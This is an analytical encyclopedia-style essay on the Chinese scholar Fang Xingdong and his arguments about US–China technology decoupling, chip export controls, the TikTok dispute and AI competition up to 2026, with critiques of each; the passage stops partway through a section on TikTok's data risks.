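# Fang Xingdong on US–China Technology Rivalry, Decoupling and AI Competition

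## Who Fang Xingdong is and how he came to write about the technology rivalry

Fang Xingdong (方兴东, born 1969) is a Chinese internet scholar, commentator and former entrepreneur. He founded Blogchina, an early Chinese blogging site, and ChinaLabs, a consultancy that studies the internet industry. He is now a professor in the School of Media and International Culture at Zhejiang University. Most of his work is about China's internet companies, the history of the internet in China and the rules that govern it. Since at least 2012 he has also written about the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced technology.

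Technology decoupling (科技脱钩) means deliberately cutting the technological ties between the United States and China, in parts, research, investment and markets. For two decades, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, internet protocols, hardware, software, services and technical standards all crossed the border to some degree. Export controls, one of the tools for decoupling, are government rules that forbid the sale of specified goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. In this dispute they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Fang uses the term technology hegemony (科技霸权) for American dominance of core technologies and the use of that dominance for political and economic ends. The term is an accusation as well as a description, because the Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan* (霸权), implies bullying.

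Hardly anyone disputes that some decoupling is happening. Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called a partial decoupling "well underway" and thought the US government more likely to cut too many technological ties than too few. The dispute is over motive. American officials cite national security, while Fang argues in his 2022 essay *丢掉幻想，直面美国"科技脱钩"* ("Drop illusions and face America's technology decoupling") that the United States wants to keep its hegemony. He had long made a version of that argument, first about a company and later about the US government.

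### From blogging to the university

Fang earned two degrees at Xi'an Jiaotong University, in 1991 and 1994. He launched Blogchina, later renamed Bokee, in 2002 and coined *boke* (博客), the Chinese word for a blog. In CorpWatch's *CHINA*, a news report about Microsoft's removal of a Chinese blog, the consultant Duncan Clark estimated that China had about three million blog sites and that the number doubled about every five months. A *Washington Post* article of February 2006 called Bokee the largest blog service provider in China. Bokee had raised venture capital the year before, but the business soon faltered.

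Fang then moved into academia, finishing a doctorate in journalism and communication at Tsinghua University in 2006. Huanqiu's *方兴东* (2020), a short profile on the *Global Times* website, lists his later posts: postdoctoral researcher at Zhejiang University and at the State Information Center, a government research body; dean of the journalism school at Shantou University; visiting scholar at the University of Southern California for a year in 2019; and director of an institute for internet and society at Zhejiang University of Media and Communications (浙江传媒学院). That university is separate from Zhejiang University (浙江大学), where he works now and which he was giving as his affiliation in articles by 2022.

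He also started the Oral History of the Internet, a project to record the recollections of people who built the network, and led a state-funded study that used oral history to trace fifty years of the global internet. The profile credits him with more than 70 papers in leading Chinese journals and 30 books, and calls his paper on WeChat the most cited in Chinese journalism and communication studies in ten years. It comes from a newspaper that publishes him, so its praise calls for slight caution, but he plainly knows the industry he writes about from the inside.

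### Microsoft in 1999

In 1999 Fang published a book whose title translates roughly as *Stand Up to Challenge Microsoft's Hegemony*. According to the *Washington Post* article quoted in the blog post *They're pursuing freedom, but it results in less freedom* (2006), the book attacked Microsoft's market dominance as a threat to national security.

The book appeared during a public fight over Venus, a Microsoft project that Bill Gates presented in Shenzhen on 10 March 1999. Microsoft's *Bill Gates Previews Exciting Range of Computing Devices Designed Specifically for China* (1999) describes Venus as a platform for cheap devices that would plug into a television and give families web browsing, email, games and educational software. The devices were to run Windows CE, Microsoft's operating system for small machines. The plan looked sensible because China had 320 million television sets and only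 2.1 million internet users. But Michael Robinson, an internet consultant in Beijing, was suspicious of it. He wrote in *Time* that Chinese firms could already build such a machine, and that Windows CE was struggling in America, where it had 25 per cent of the hand-held market. He argued that millions of Chinese set-top boxes would give Windows CE the momentum it lacked at home.

Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Tech Monitor reported that Ni called for an antitrust law and a Chinese operating system, and warned against letting Microsoft keep its "technological hegemony through the generations". Ni compared the effort required to building China's atom bomb. The phrase "technological hegemony", which Fang would use in 2022, was therefore already in print in 1999. The idea has stayed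 in circulation since. *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, from Tracking People's Daily, translates a more recent article in which the scholar Cai Cuihong defines "digital hegemony" as the conversion of advantages in technology, platforms, data and rules into a force for dominating the global order. Fang is taking part in a long-running Chinese discussion, and one should not credit him with inventing its terms.

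Fang's early campaign and his later criticism both use the word hegemony, and both warn that a country dependent on someone else's core technology is exposed to whoever controls it. In 1999 his opponent was Microsoft, a monopolist that many Americans were also complaining about, in a federal antitrust case. By 2022 his opponent was the US government. Fang was also a businessman for part of this period, and by the mid-2000s Microsoft ran a blog service in China that competed with his own.

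### Cisco, Huawei and the turn to politics

Slides that Fang prepared for ChinaLabs in October 2012 show the step from company to government. A week earlier, the US House Intelligence Committee had named Huawei and ZTE, China's two big telecoms equipment makers, as a major security threat. The committee wanted regulators to block the two companies' mergers and acquisitions in the United States and government systems to exclude their equipment, as Pennington (2012) reported in *US panel* for the Associated Press.

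Fang (2012), in *思科华为十年之战* ("The ten-year war between Cisco and Huawei"), treats the committee's report as a commercial attack made through politics. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, had sued Huawei in January 2003 for copying its source code and infringing its patents, and the companies settled in July 2004. Fang considers the suit a complete failure for Cisco. Over the decade Cisco's revenue rose from $18 billion to $43 billion, while Huawei's rose more than eightfold, from 22 billion yuan to 185 billion. Cisco kept a gross margin of 62 per cent and, by his figures, made 60 per cent of its sales in the American market. Fang argues that Cisco had to keep a cheaper rival out of that market and turned to Congress because it could no longer win on technology or patents. He concludes that American companies and politicians use each other.

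The evidence for Cisco's role is suggestive. Fang cites a *Washington Post* report that Cisco had circulated a seven-page document on Huawei and national security in September 2011, and that congressional staff had heard the same wording from lobbyists for other technology firms. He adds that 73 members of Congress held investments in Cisco, but this proves little, because a great many Americans did. More seriously, he never addresses the committee's actual worry, that Huawei's equipment was a risk. Cisco may well have wanted Huawei out for selfish reasons, but the equipment may still have been a risk. Fang also calls the affair the landmark of America's "real decline", a very large conclusion that he bases on one congressional report.

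In the slides, Fang also argues from reciprocity. He asks why Washington stopped Huawei but allowed Lenovo to buy IBM's computer business, and answers that the profits and the security in personal computers both lie in the processor and the operating system, which Intel and Microsoft controlled. He then applies the American reasoning to American products. If a Huawei router is suspect because it might send data home, then so are the hundreds of millions of Chinese computers with Windows and Intel processors, the Android phones, the iPhones and the Cisco routers, and China could restrict them all by the same standard. Fang is repeating the 1999 case against Microsoft, this time in reply to Congress.

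He did not quite recommend it, and called it a dangerous game that would drag Microsoft, Apple, Google and Intel into politics and damage a global market from which everyone gained. His forecast was fairly accurate. Lawfare's *Of Gooses and Ganders and Cybersecurity* noted that a Chinese magazine soon afterwards named Cisco as the gravest threat to the country's information security. In 2014 Chinese regulators investigated Microsoft under the anti-monopoly law, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations described reports that linked the investigation to US–China tensions over cybersecurity.

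Fang later reversed his view of which country had more to lose from a technology trade war. In 2012 he thought it was the United States, because he put American firms' business in China at around a trillion (he names no currency) and Chinese firms' business in America in the tens of billions. In the 2022 essay he says the fight puts China at a disadvantage, because America has a complete innovation ecosystem of its own and China had built its companies on American technology. He had moved from comparing sales to comparing how much each country depended on the other for parts, which is a better measure of who gets hurt first.

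### Cyber sovereignty

Accounts of Fang often call him a proponent of cyber sovereignty, the principle that a state has the right to govern the internet on its own territory. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019), which the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations wrote with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University, defends the principle by arguing that sovereignty covered land when people lived by farming, spread to sea, air and space with industry, and is changing again in the information age. Cyber sovereignty remains China's official position. In July 2026 China submitted a paper on cyber governance to a new United Nations body on security in information technology, and Fudan University's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) collects experts' praise for China's advocacy of digital sovereignty.

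Critics think the principle serves mainly to justify control. McKune and Ahmed (2018), in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*, argue that the core of the Chinese version is the regime's absolute control over what its people experience online, and that China promotes this version abroad through bodies such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security group.

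Fang's own words from these years support a narrower position than the doctrine. In the 2012 slides he worries about foreign equipment in Chinese networks, and he claims that the United States is the only country with an offensive national security strategy while all others only defend themselves. He offers no evidence for this claim, and it is hard to believe of every other country. Fang uses these worries to accuse Washington of a double standard, in the name of open markets and fair competition, though a government could use them to justify sovereignty over its networks.

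The closest Fang comes to stating a position on control of speech is a remark from 2006. Zhao Jing, a blogger who wrote under the name Anti, used Microsoft's blogging service to publish political commentary and predicted that the company would delete the blog rather than risk being blocked in China. Fang told the *Washington Post* that he understood Zhao's views but not the methods. He said political blogging put pressure on everyone in the business and could destroy blogging in China. Fang was reasoning as someone with a company to protect. He treated the state's power over blogs as a fact, and neither defended it as a right nor objected to it.

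### Where he publishes

Fang's best-known pieces on the rivalry appeared in *Global Times* (环球时报), a strongly nationalist daily that belongs to the *People's Daily* group. Its opinion pages handle American material in a recognisable way. Hao's 2022 article *如何看这波"中美科技脱钩"说* ("How to view the latest talk of technology decoupling") lists the instruments described in Bateman's report, including export controls, investment reviews, refused licences and visa bans. Bateman worried that Washington lacked a strategy and might go too far, but Hao concludes that decoupling is meant to slow China down and push it out of high-end industry. Zhang's later article *警惕科技新冷战，遏华注定徒劳* ("Beware a new technology cold war; containing China is doomed to fail") cites Britain's old restrictions on exporting industrial technology, which Zhang says only pushed America into self-reliance.

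Essays in *Global Times* are short and partly meant to strengthen readers' resolve. Writers there nearly always say that America seeks hegemony, so when Fang says it too, we learn little about how he weighed the matter. His concessions are more informative. In 2022 he admitted that Chinese firms would suffer unavoidable losses and that nobody yet knew whether the American strategy would work, a much less optimistic view than Zhang's.

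His journal articles are longer and more analytical, with definitions and comparisons that a newspaper column leaves out. Many have co-authors. For instance, he wrote the 2023 article on ChatGPT with Zhong Xiangming, so its claims belong to both of them. Chinese journals, like newspapers, work under party supervision, so open criticism of Beijing's policy is unlikely in either.

### The events he responds to

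By 2020 American unease about Chinese technology had spread from telecoms equipment to consumer apps. Kuo (2020), in *Fear of a red tech planet*, thought that Americans had swung from underrating Chinese innovation to overrating it, and were as wrong the second time as the first. Fang dates the start of decoupling to 2018, and his 2022 essay came out in June of that year, four months before the broad controls on chips. The main events are these:

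- In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a ban it lifted that July; Congress restricted federal purchases from ZTE and Huawei in August, and export controls on Huawei itself followed in May 2019.
- On 6 August 2020 President Trump signed the first order against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.
- On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them.
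- On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public.
- On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

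## His case for facing technology decoupling, and the chip controls that followed

In an essay on decoupling published in *Global Times* on 8 June 2022, Fang argues that President Biden kept and hardened President Trump's policy. Fang divides the policy into three methods. First, the United States uses its dominant position to stop leading Chinese companies such as Huawei from rising. Second, it uses its lead in technology to cut ties that Chinese industry has long relied on, which slows China's overall development. Third, it uses ideology, or "values diplomacy" (价值观外交), to make other countries take sides and to rearrange the world's supply chains from the top down.

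The essay does not mention chips, but four months later chip controls combined all three methods. These controls can cripple a single company, they hold back every industry that needs computing power, and they work properly only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines cooperate. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, lists allied support as one of the policy's difficulties.

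Fang did not expect a new president to change much. He says the American government and policy elite agree on decoupling, and that the strategy is drawn up, the agencies are staffed and the laws are starting to take effect. In April 2022, when the State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, he likened Biden's approach to positional warfare (阵地战), a slow form of fighting in which armies dig in and hold ground. He tells readers to drop their illusions because he expects the pressure on Chinese companies to last a long time.

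### The losses, the asymmetry and the proposals

Fang says China should expect repeated shocks to its supply chains and have plans ready for them. He writes that Chinese companies can no longer build on American technology, and that China should accept losses while they wean themselves off it.

Fang therefore describes the fight as asymmetric. America can fall back on its own innovation ecosystem, the universities, basic research, firms, suppliers and users that together produce new technology. When trade stops, American firms mostly lose customers, which reduces their income, while Chinese firms lose parts, and a firm that loses its only supplier may have no product to sell. Huawei is the obvious example. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025), in an article on America's "technology war", report that its smartphones fell from second place in the world to outside the top five.

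Most of Fang's remedies are slow. He wants companies to give up cheap research and development, treat heavy research spending as a normal cost, and keep working on core technology for years. He says China needs world-class universities and stronger basic research, with research money going mainly to young and middle-aged scientists. He wants the government to set one technology policy at the top level and coordinate the ministries that now divide the subject by sector and separate domestic from foreign business. He also wants first-rate think tanks to study the United States continuously.

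Most of this is sensible but vague. Fang gives no target for research spending, names no ministry and doesn't say what China should cut to pay for any of it. He may also have a personal interest in the call for think tanks, since he founded a consultancy and directs a research centre. Better universities take decades to produce results, so they would be little help to a company that runs out of processors next quarter.

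### Openness and the one-fifth figure

In the essay, Fang thinks America's real purpose is to push China out of globalisation. In his view, China would help America do this if it took independent innovation (自主创新), the Chinese policy aim of developing core technologies at home, to mean closing itself off. He wants China to keep selling in America and Europe, look for growth elsewhere, and run a more open system of innovation than the American one.

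He had made a similar argument about Russia. When Moscow announced that its networks had kept running through a test disconnection from the global internet, Fang saw the test as a way to stay connected more reliably, because nobody could now threaten Russia with disconnection. Independence, to him, means being able to survive being cut off. Western critics saw a threat to internet freedom, and they had a point, because a government can close off a network that can run alone.

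To show how much room China has outside the West, Fang writes that American and European internet users together make up only one fifth of the world's total. He gives no source, but one can check the arithmetic roughly. In a later article Fang puts American users at about 300 million and the world's social media users at more than five billion, so take five billion as the total for internet users:

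- One fifth of 5 billion is 1 billion. Take away 300 million Americans and Europe has to supply 700 million.
- The whole continent, with Russia, has about 745 million people. The figure works if about 94 per cent of them are online.
- The European Union has about 450 million people. Even if every one of them were online, the share would be (300 + 450) ÷ 5,000, or 15 per cent.

The figure is about right for the widest definition of Europe but too high for the European Union, and a stricter count would strengthen his argument.

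Fang's figure is a poor guide to revenue because it counts users, who do not all spend the same amount. The United States and the European Union produce around two fifths of the world's output, so a company shut out of both loses far more than a fifth of its possible revenue. Fang, the founder of ChinaLabs, had used the same kind of number for a different purpose in November 2014. In the essay that Watching America's *Internet Summit Ends Unipolar Internet Age* reproduces, he noted that Americans had fallen below 10 per cent of the world's three billion internet users, and concluded that America should no longer monopolise the making of internet rules. User counts make sense for deciding who should have a say in those rules, but much less for estimating who will buy a company's products.

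A bigger gap in Fang's case is that new customers in Africa or Southeast Asia cannot sell China an advanced chipmaking machine. Decoupling hurts China mainly by cutting off supplies, and the suppliers are in a few rich countries, mostly American allies. In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States* (2023), Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, reached the opposite conclusion to Fang. He wants a closed-loop domestic supply chain in which Chinese chip companies buy from and sell to each other, and he expects American controls to make that choice easier for them. Lu's argument seems stronger on chips, because openness doesn't help when the other side refuses to sell, but Fang's advice holds up well for apps, phones and cars.

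### When Washington might stop

Fang names three situations in which the United States might end decoupling. The first is that China masters core technology and has the foundations to lead innovation. The second is that Chinese companies become strong enough to beat American ones in world markets. The third is that China breaks the "reinforcing loop" (增强回路) by which America profits from the technology war, so that decoupling hurts the United States more than it hurts China. He predicts that Washington will not readily give up the strategy until the two countries reach a new balance of technological power, and that shocks such as the war in Ukraine will strengthen its resolve.

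The conditions are hard to reconcile with his own account of American motives. He says Washington attacks Chinese companies because they are rising. If so, a company that starts to beat its American rivals should expect more pressure, at least until it has won so completely that pressure is pointless. Huawei was gaining on its rivals when the sanctions came, and TikTok became a political target after it gained a large American audience. Making the pressure more damaging to America avoids this problem, because it gives Washington a reason to stop even if China has not already won.

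The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because Fang never says how anyone would recognise a new balance of power. Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping (2026), in *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* ("Strategic stalemate under Trump 2.0"), think the two countries are entering a long, general stalemate. This stalemate could count as the new balance, in which case the controls should be ending, or as the struggle that comes before it. Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao (2025), in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0"), make the bolder prediction that Washington cannot sustain its present China policy for long, because American opinion is dividing, allies lack enthusiasm and the gap in power is narrowing.

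### Tightening from 2022, then a partial retreat

For two and a half years, events supported Fang's argument. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* records that the Commerce Department expanded its October 2022 chip rules twice, in October 2023 and December 2024. Officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of critical technologies. But Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls spread to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries.

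Each round of controls responded to a workaround for the previous one. Late in 2023 Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to comply with the rules. De Zheng (德正, 2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, puts its performance at 15 to 30 per cent of that of Nvidia's flagship H100. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and Luo Yunmei (羅昀玫), drawing on a MarketWatch report, cites an estimate that it outperforms the H100 by 20 per cent at inference, which means running a model after training. The officials who wrote the early rules had not understood how much inference would matter.

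The December 2024 round targeted memory. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, list three main parts: controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor; the foreign direct product rule, by which Washington controls goods made abroad with American technology; and additions to the Entity List of companies that need a licence to buy. They also warn that China had stockpiled so much beforehand that the rules might already be partly obsolete. The AI Diffusion Framework followed on 13 January 2025 and tried to manage the spread of AI worldwide. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes the irony that DeepSeek released its R1 model a week later.

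In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and in July it allowed them again on condition that the American government take 15 per cent of the revenue. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, read the loosening as tactical, within a system of controls that had grown from a small yard into a large one with deep walls. They count 3,163 entities of all nationalities on the Entity List by 29 September 2025, when a new rule extended its restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a company on the list.

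In December 2025 the administration went further and began licensing Nvidia's stronger H200 case by case. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records the objection that factories making H200s for China would make fewer chips for American customers. By mid-2026 Washington was tightening controls again. A *Global Times* report, reposted by China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, quotes a Chinese trade researcher who objects to rules that single out companies because their headquarters are in China. According to the same report, a chip industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips may have left before the new limits.

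Fang's forecast has held up in a weak form. Four years on, no administration has ended the policy, but in 2026 Washington was licensing sales of a chip it had earlier blocked, even though China had not yet mastered core technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains the H20 decision as an attempt to keep China dependent on American AI technology. Fang's essay doesn't consider this motive. It assumes that a country bent on hegemony will withhold its technology, when it may do better by selling it. Fang might have foreseen this, since he complained in 1999 that China was buying too much from Microsoft.

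DW (2025) reported that new Chinese guidance limiting foreign chips in state-funded data centres had forced some projects to halt before construction. One of these, in the northwest, had planned to use Nvidia chips. Here the decoupling came from the Chinese side, which fits Fang's wish for home-grown core technology but is hard to reconcile with his picture of Washington pushing China out of an open world.

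### Rare earths and the price of decoupling

The best test of Fang's idea of raising the cost to America came in early October 2025, when Beijing announced sweeping restrictions on rare earths and related technologies. China dominates the supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It had been building up controls on critical minerals for some time. Kardon's *Rocks vs. Chips* describes them as a parallel regime, with each country applying pressure from opposite ends of the supply chain. *AI Keeps China, U.S. From Decoupling Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea on 30 October, and that both governments suspended export controls for a year. The US suspension included the new rule on subsidiaries.

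This is good evidence that Washington responds to costs, and does so faster than it responds to Chinese progress in technology. It is weaker evidence for Fang's exact claim, because the threat led to a truce without breaking the loop. The governments traded away recent measures but left the core of the chip controls in place, and DW reported that Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits after the summit. The deal was also for only one year, expiring in the autumn of 2026.

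The financial figures also don't show that America lost more than China. Luo puts Nvidia's revenue from China at $17.1 billion in its last financial year, or 13.1 per cent of its sales. After the April 2025 ban, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and its rival AMD wrote off $800 million. These losses were painful, but Nvidia could carry on without an eighth of its sales, while Chinese AI companies had no equal substitute for its chips. Fang described this asymmetry in 2022.

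### Have the controls already failed?

Lü Benfu (吕本富, 2025), vice-president of a Chinese society for innovation strategy, argues in *在良性竞争中共同拓展AI边界* ("Pushing the frontier of AI together through benign competition") that events have repeatedly embarrassed the American hawks. In Lü's account, China's leading models reached the world's top rank while Washington denied China advanced processors, so the blockade sped up the independent system it was meant to prevent. Lü adds that the contest no longer depends on one link in the supply chain, citing Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, as evidence that a company can win by building everything from chips to applications together.

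The argument about models is flawed because good Chinese models show only that the controls did not stop China, which might still have done better with more chips. Chinese companies also had H20s, stockpiles and some smuggled hardware through much of this period, so the ban Lü describes did not cut off their supply completely. The TPU is an odd example too, because Google relies on the kind of advanced chip factory that the controls keep out of China's reach. And if the controls have failed, it is hard to see why Lü wants Washington to relax them.

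*Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (Smith, 2026) argues, to the contrary, that export controls are holding Chinese AI back. McGuire (2025), a former National Security Council official, told Congress in November 2025 that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best, and that China had spent $385 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than on oil. By these measures China has not mastered core technology, though it is making progress. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's newest model ran on Huawei chips and that China's chip exports had risen 83.7 per cent in a year.

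Lü's argument about motivation is better supported. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) also argues, from the American side, that cutting off supply pushes China to build its own chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*, says the industry would not have done so without American pressure. Huawei gains from saying this, but it is what Fang hoped for when he told readers to turn pressure into drive. A policy can slow China now and still leave it less dependent later, so Smith and Lü may both prove partly right.

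*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to examine how much each country depends on the other's AI technology. Its first author is Hanming Fang, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, not Fang Xingdong. The researchers trained a language model to identify AI patents in both countries. About 97 per cent of the patents it flags concern AI, and it finds about 91 per cent of all AI patents. China now grants more AI patents a year than the United States, and AI's share of all patents is similar in the two countries. Citations between the two countries' patents have increased over time, but Chinese AI patents draw heavily on American frontier technology, much more than American patents draw on Chinese work.

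This supports Fang Xingdong's claim of asymmetry, and the economists likewise expect tighter restrictions to hurt China more. But it weakens his claim that Chinese companies could no longer build on American technology, since in AI they evidently still do. Anyone can read and cite a patent, so citations track the flow of ideas but are a poor measure of who can buy a processor. China could catch up in ideas and remain short of chips, or the reverse.

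### The security case, and Fang's answer

The American case for the controls is that selling advanced chips to China would strengthen a rival's armed forces by supplying the input it most lacks. Militaries use AI, and the most capable AI needs enormous numbers of these chips, which America and its allies can make well but China cannot yet. McGuire calls advanced semiconductors China's largest strategic dependency on the United States and its allies, and America's largest advantage in AI.

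Fang published his fullest reply before the 2022 rules, on 15 September 2020, the day a ban cut Huawei off from chipmakers such as TSMC, Qualcomm and Samsung. He calls the security charges against Chinese companies baseless. He points to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which showed how much intelligence America collects through phones and the internet, and argues that Washington's real worry is that it would collect less from countries that bought Chinese equipment. He adds an economic motive, quoting a speech in which the US attorney general, William Barr, warned that China's lead in 5G could give it control of a vast future market.

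This has some force as a reply about telecoms equipment, since Barr did talk about money and America does spy on its allies. But it doesn't answer the case for chip controls, which rests on the fear of what China's army might do with American chips. America's record of surveillance, however bad, has no bearing on that. That fear has some basis. DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器* (2026) reported that Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, both with long-standing ties to China's defence industry, had recently obtained servers containing Nvidia's A100, a chip that Washington has barred from China since 2022.

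American law seems to strengthen Fang's suspicion about motive. Cai and Wang point out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 ties national security to American leadership in innovation and manufacturing. If leadership is part of security, a Chinese company can threaten security just by catching up, and what officials call security is then close to what Fang calls hegemony. The 15 per cent levy on H20 sales also supports his case. Officials should have refused the sales if they thought the chip dangerous, and had no security reason to stop them in April if they thought it harmless.

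## The TikTok dispute and the idea of a technology cold war

Fang treats the TikTok dispute and the chip controls as parts of one campaign. The chip controls restrict what American companies may sell to China, whereas in the TikTok dispute Washington tried to end Chinese ownership of an app popular with Americans. In his essay of 15 September 2020, Fang notes that President Trump's deadline for ByteDance to agree to a sale fell on the same day as Huawei's chip cut-off.

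### From the 2020 orders to the 2026 settlement

Trump's first order, on 6 August 2020, gave Americans 45 days to stop doing business with ByteDance. It relied on a statute that lets a president restrict foreign commerce in an emergency. A second order, eight days later, told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Federal judges blocked the ban before it took effect, partly because the emergency statute does not let a president restrict the exchange of information. President Biden withdrew the first order in June 2021 and opened a review of foreign apps instead. In *The Complex Case of TikTok in the United States*, Rinehart attributes this change to the court challenge. By March 2023, Biden's officials reportedly wanted a sale too (Fortune, *Biden’s reported plan to force TikTok sale has China accusing the U.S.*, 2023).

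Congress then supplied the legal power that the president had lacked. On 13 March 2024, the House passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act by a large bipartisan majority. ChinaFile warned at the time that Beijing might not let ByteDance sell. The final version, which Biden signed in April, gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to give up control of TikTok's American business. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies could no longer carry the app after that date.

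The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The justices based their decision on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million Americans, not on the fear of propaganda. TikTok shut itself down the next night, and a social media post by Trump brought it back about 12 hours later (Zhang and Sun, 2025, *TikTok’s digital drama at the forefront of a new Cold War*). On 20 January, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The app returned to American app stores on 13 February (DFRLab, 2025, *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu’s brief popularity reveal about US-China relations*). Trump kept extending the delay. According to *Efforts to ban TikTok in the United States*, the ban was law until 22 January 2026, but nobody enforced it.

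On that day a joint venture took over the American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15 per cent, ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold most of the rest. The venture manages American users' data and retrains the recommendation algorithm on it, while ByteDance keeps the advertising and shopping business. Beijing had a say in the deal because, as Zhang and Sun explain, the algorithm falls under Chinese export controls, so ByteDance could not have sold it without permission.

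### What Fang wrote about TikTok

In his 2020 essay, Fang explains the attack on TikTok in terms of the foundations of American hegemony, which he thinks are Washington's armed forces, Wall Street's capital, Hollywood's culture and Silicon Valley's technology. He says technology increasingly supports the other three. TikTok competes with both Silicon Valley and Hollywood, though Fang does not draw that conclusion. He complains that the United States chose political force even though it was strong enough to win by competing openly.

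On 18 February 2021 Fang predicted that the Biden administration would care more about the moral high ground and make less use of crude methods such as forcing TikTok's sale, while continuing to hold back Huawei's 5G business and China's access to high-end chips. He was right about chips, and about TikTok for roughly two years, until the administration reportedly pushed for a sale in March 2023. In April 2024 Biden signed a law that compelled one.

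Fang had dropped his optimism by the time he wrote his fullest statement on the subject. In *封禁TikTok,将引发“回火”反噬美国* ("Banning TikTok will backfire on America"), published on 7 March, Fang (2023) calls security and privacy a pretext. He argues that America could address privacy concerns by requiring TikTok to store data locally and submit to security reviews, and that TikTok could address national security concerns by filing its source code with the authorities. He expects pressure to grow and predicts that a ban would backfire in four ways.

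Fang's best prediction was about users. He argued that more than a hundred million Americans would resent losing the app, that many influencers lived off its advertising, and that politicians used it to campaign. The ban did meet strong opposition from ordinary Americans as the deadline approached, according to the Quincy Institute's *The Lessons of Tik Tok*. Project Syndicate's *The TikTok Boomerang* reports that RedNote, another Chinese app, gained 700,000 users in two days, most of them Americans leaving TikTok.

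The campaign against TikTok hardly backfired politically. Fang quoted Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman who feared that overly broad legislation would damage American free speech and the country's reputation. A year later, most members of both parties voted for the TikTok bill, and all nine Supreme Court justices then upheld it.

Fang also thought other countries would copy the ban and use it against American platforms. The governments that followed Washington mostly acted against TikTok instead. *TikTok and beyond* (Zhang, 2023) notes that Canada and Australia barred it from official devices. Fang's last prediction was that America would set the precedent for breaking up the internet, but China had already set it by blocking major American platforms since 2009.

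### Winning the users and losing the company

According to Fang, one situation in which Washington might stop decoupling is when Chinese companies have "real" technological competitiveness and can beat American ones in world markets. TikTok is an obvious case to check this against, though Fang never made the comparison himself.

TikTok has plainly had some success against its American competitors. *The geopolitics of 'platforms'* (Gray, 2021) describes a handful of American companies with immense market power and significant competition from TikTok. Washington tried to force a sale in 2020, when TikTok was doing well, and passed a law to compel one when it was doing better. On its face, this is the opposite of what the condition suggests.

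One successful app is arguably not the broad strength Fang meant. In 2020 he observed that American companies mostly control the foundations of the internet business, including its basic architecture, operating systems and the semiconductor supply chain. Zhang likewise points out that America and its allies still control core internet technology. ByteDance had outcompeted American companies for users, but it relied on Apple and Google's app stores and on Oracle to host its data. The 2024 law exploited this dependence, so Congress did not have to restrict users directly.

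But the reply is only partly convincing, because Washington treated Huawei worse than ByteDance even though Huawei had much deeper technology. In the speech that Fang quotes, Attorney General Barr put China's share of the world market for 5G infrastructure at 40 per cent. If neither an app with 170 million American users nor a leading position in telecoms equipment meets the condition, then it requires something close to general superiority, which is hard to distinguish from Fang's other condition, that China masters core technology.

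Fang's 2021 essay provides a better way to defend the argument. Fang takes from the American political scientist John Mearsheimer the premises that the United States will not tolerate China as an equal and that American elites have reason to believe they can contain it. Fang says the technology war will end only if at least one of these premises fails. A Chinese victory would therefore matter if it convinced Washington that containment was hopeless. TikTok's victory could not do that, because Congress was able to change the company's ownership by passing a law. TikTok's users kept the app from disappearing, but they had no particular loyalty to ByteDance.

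### Data and the algorithm

The security case against TikTok has two parts, the first of which concerns data. TikTok records what people watch and may collect their contacts and locations. An intelligence service could use this information to trace or blackmail someone. Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work, and the Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* (2024) argues that ByteDance has no practical way, legal or otherwise, to resist the Communist Party.

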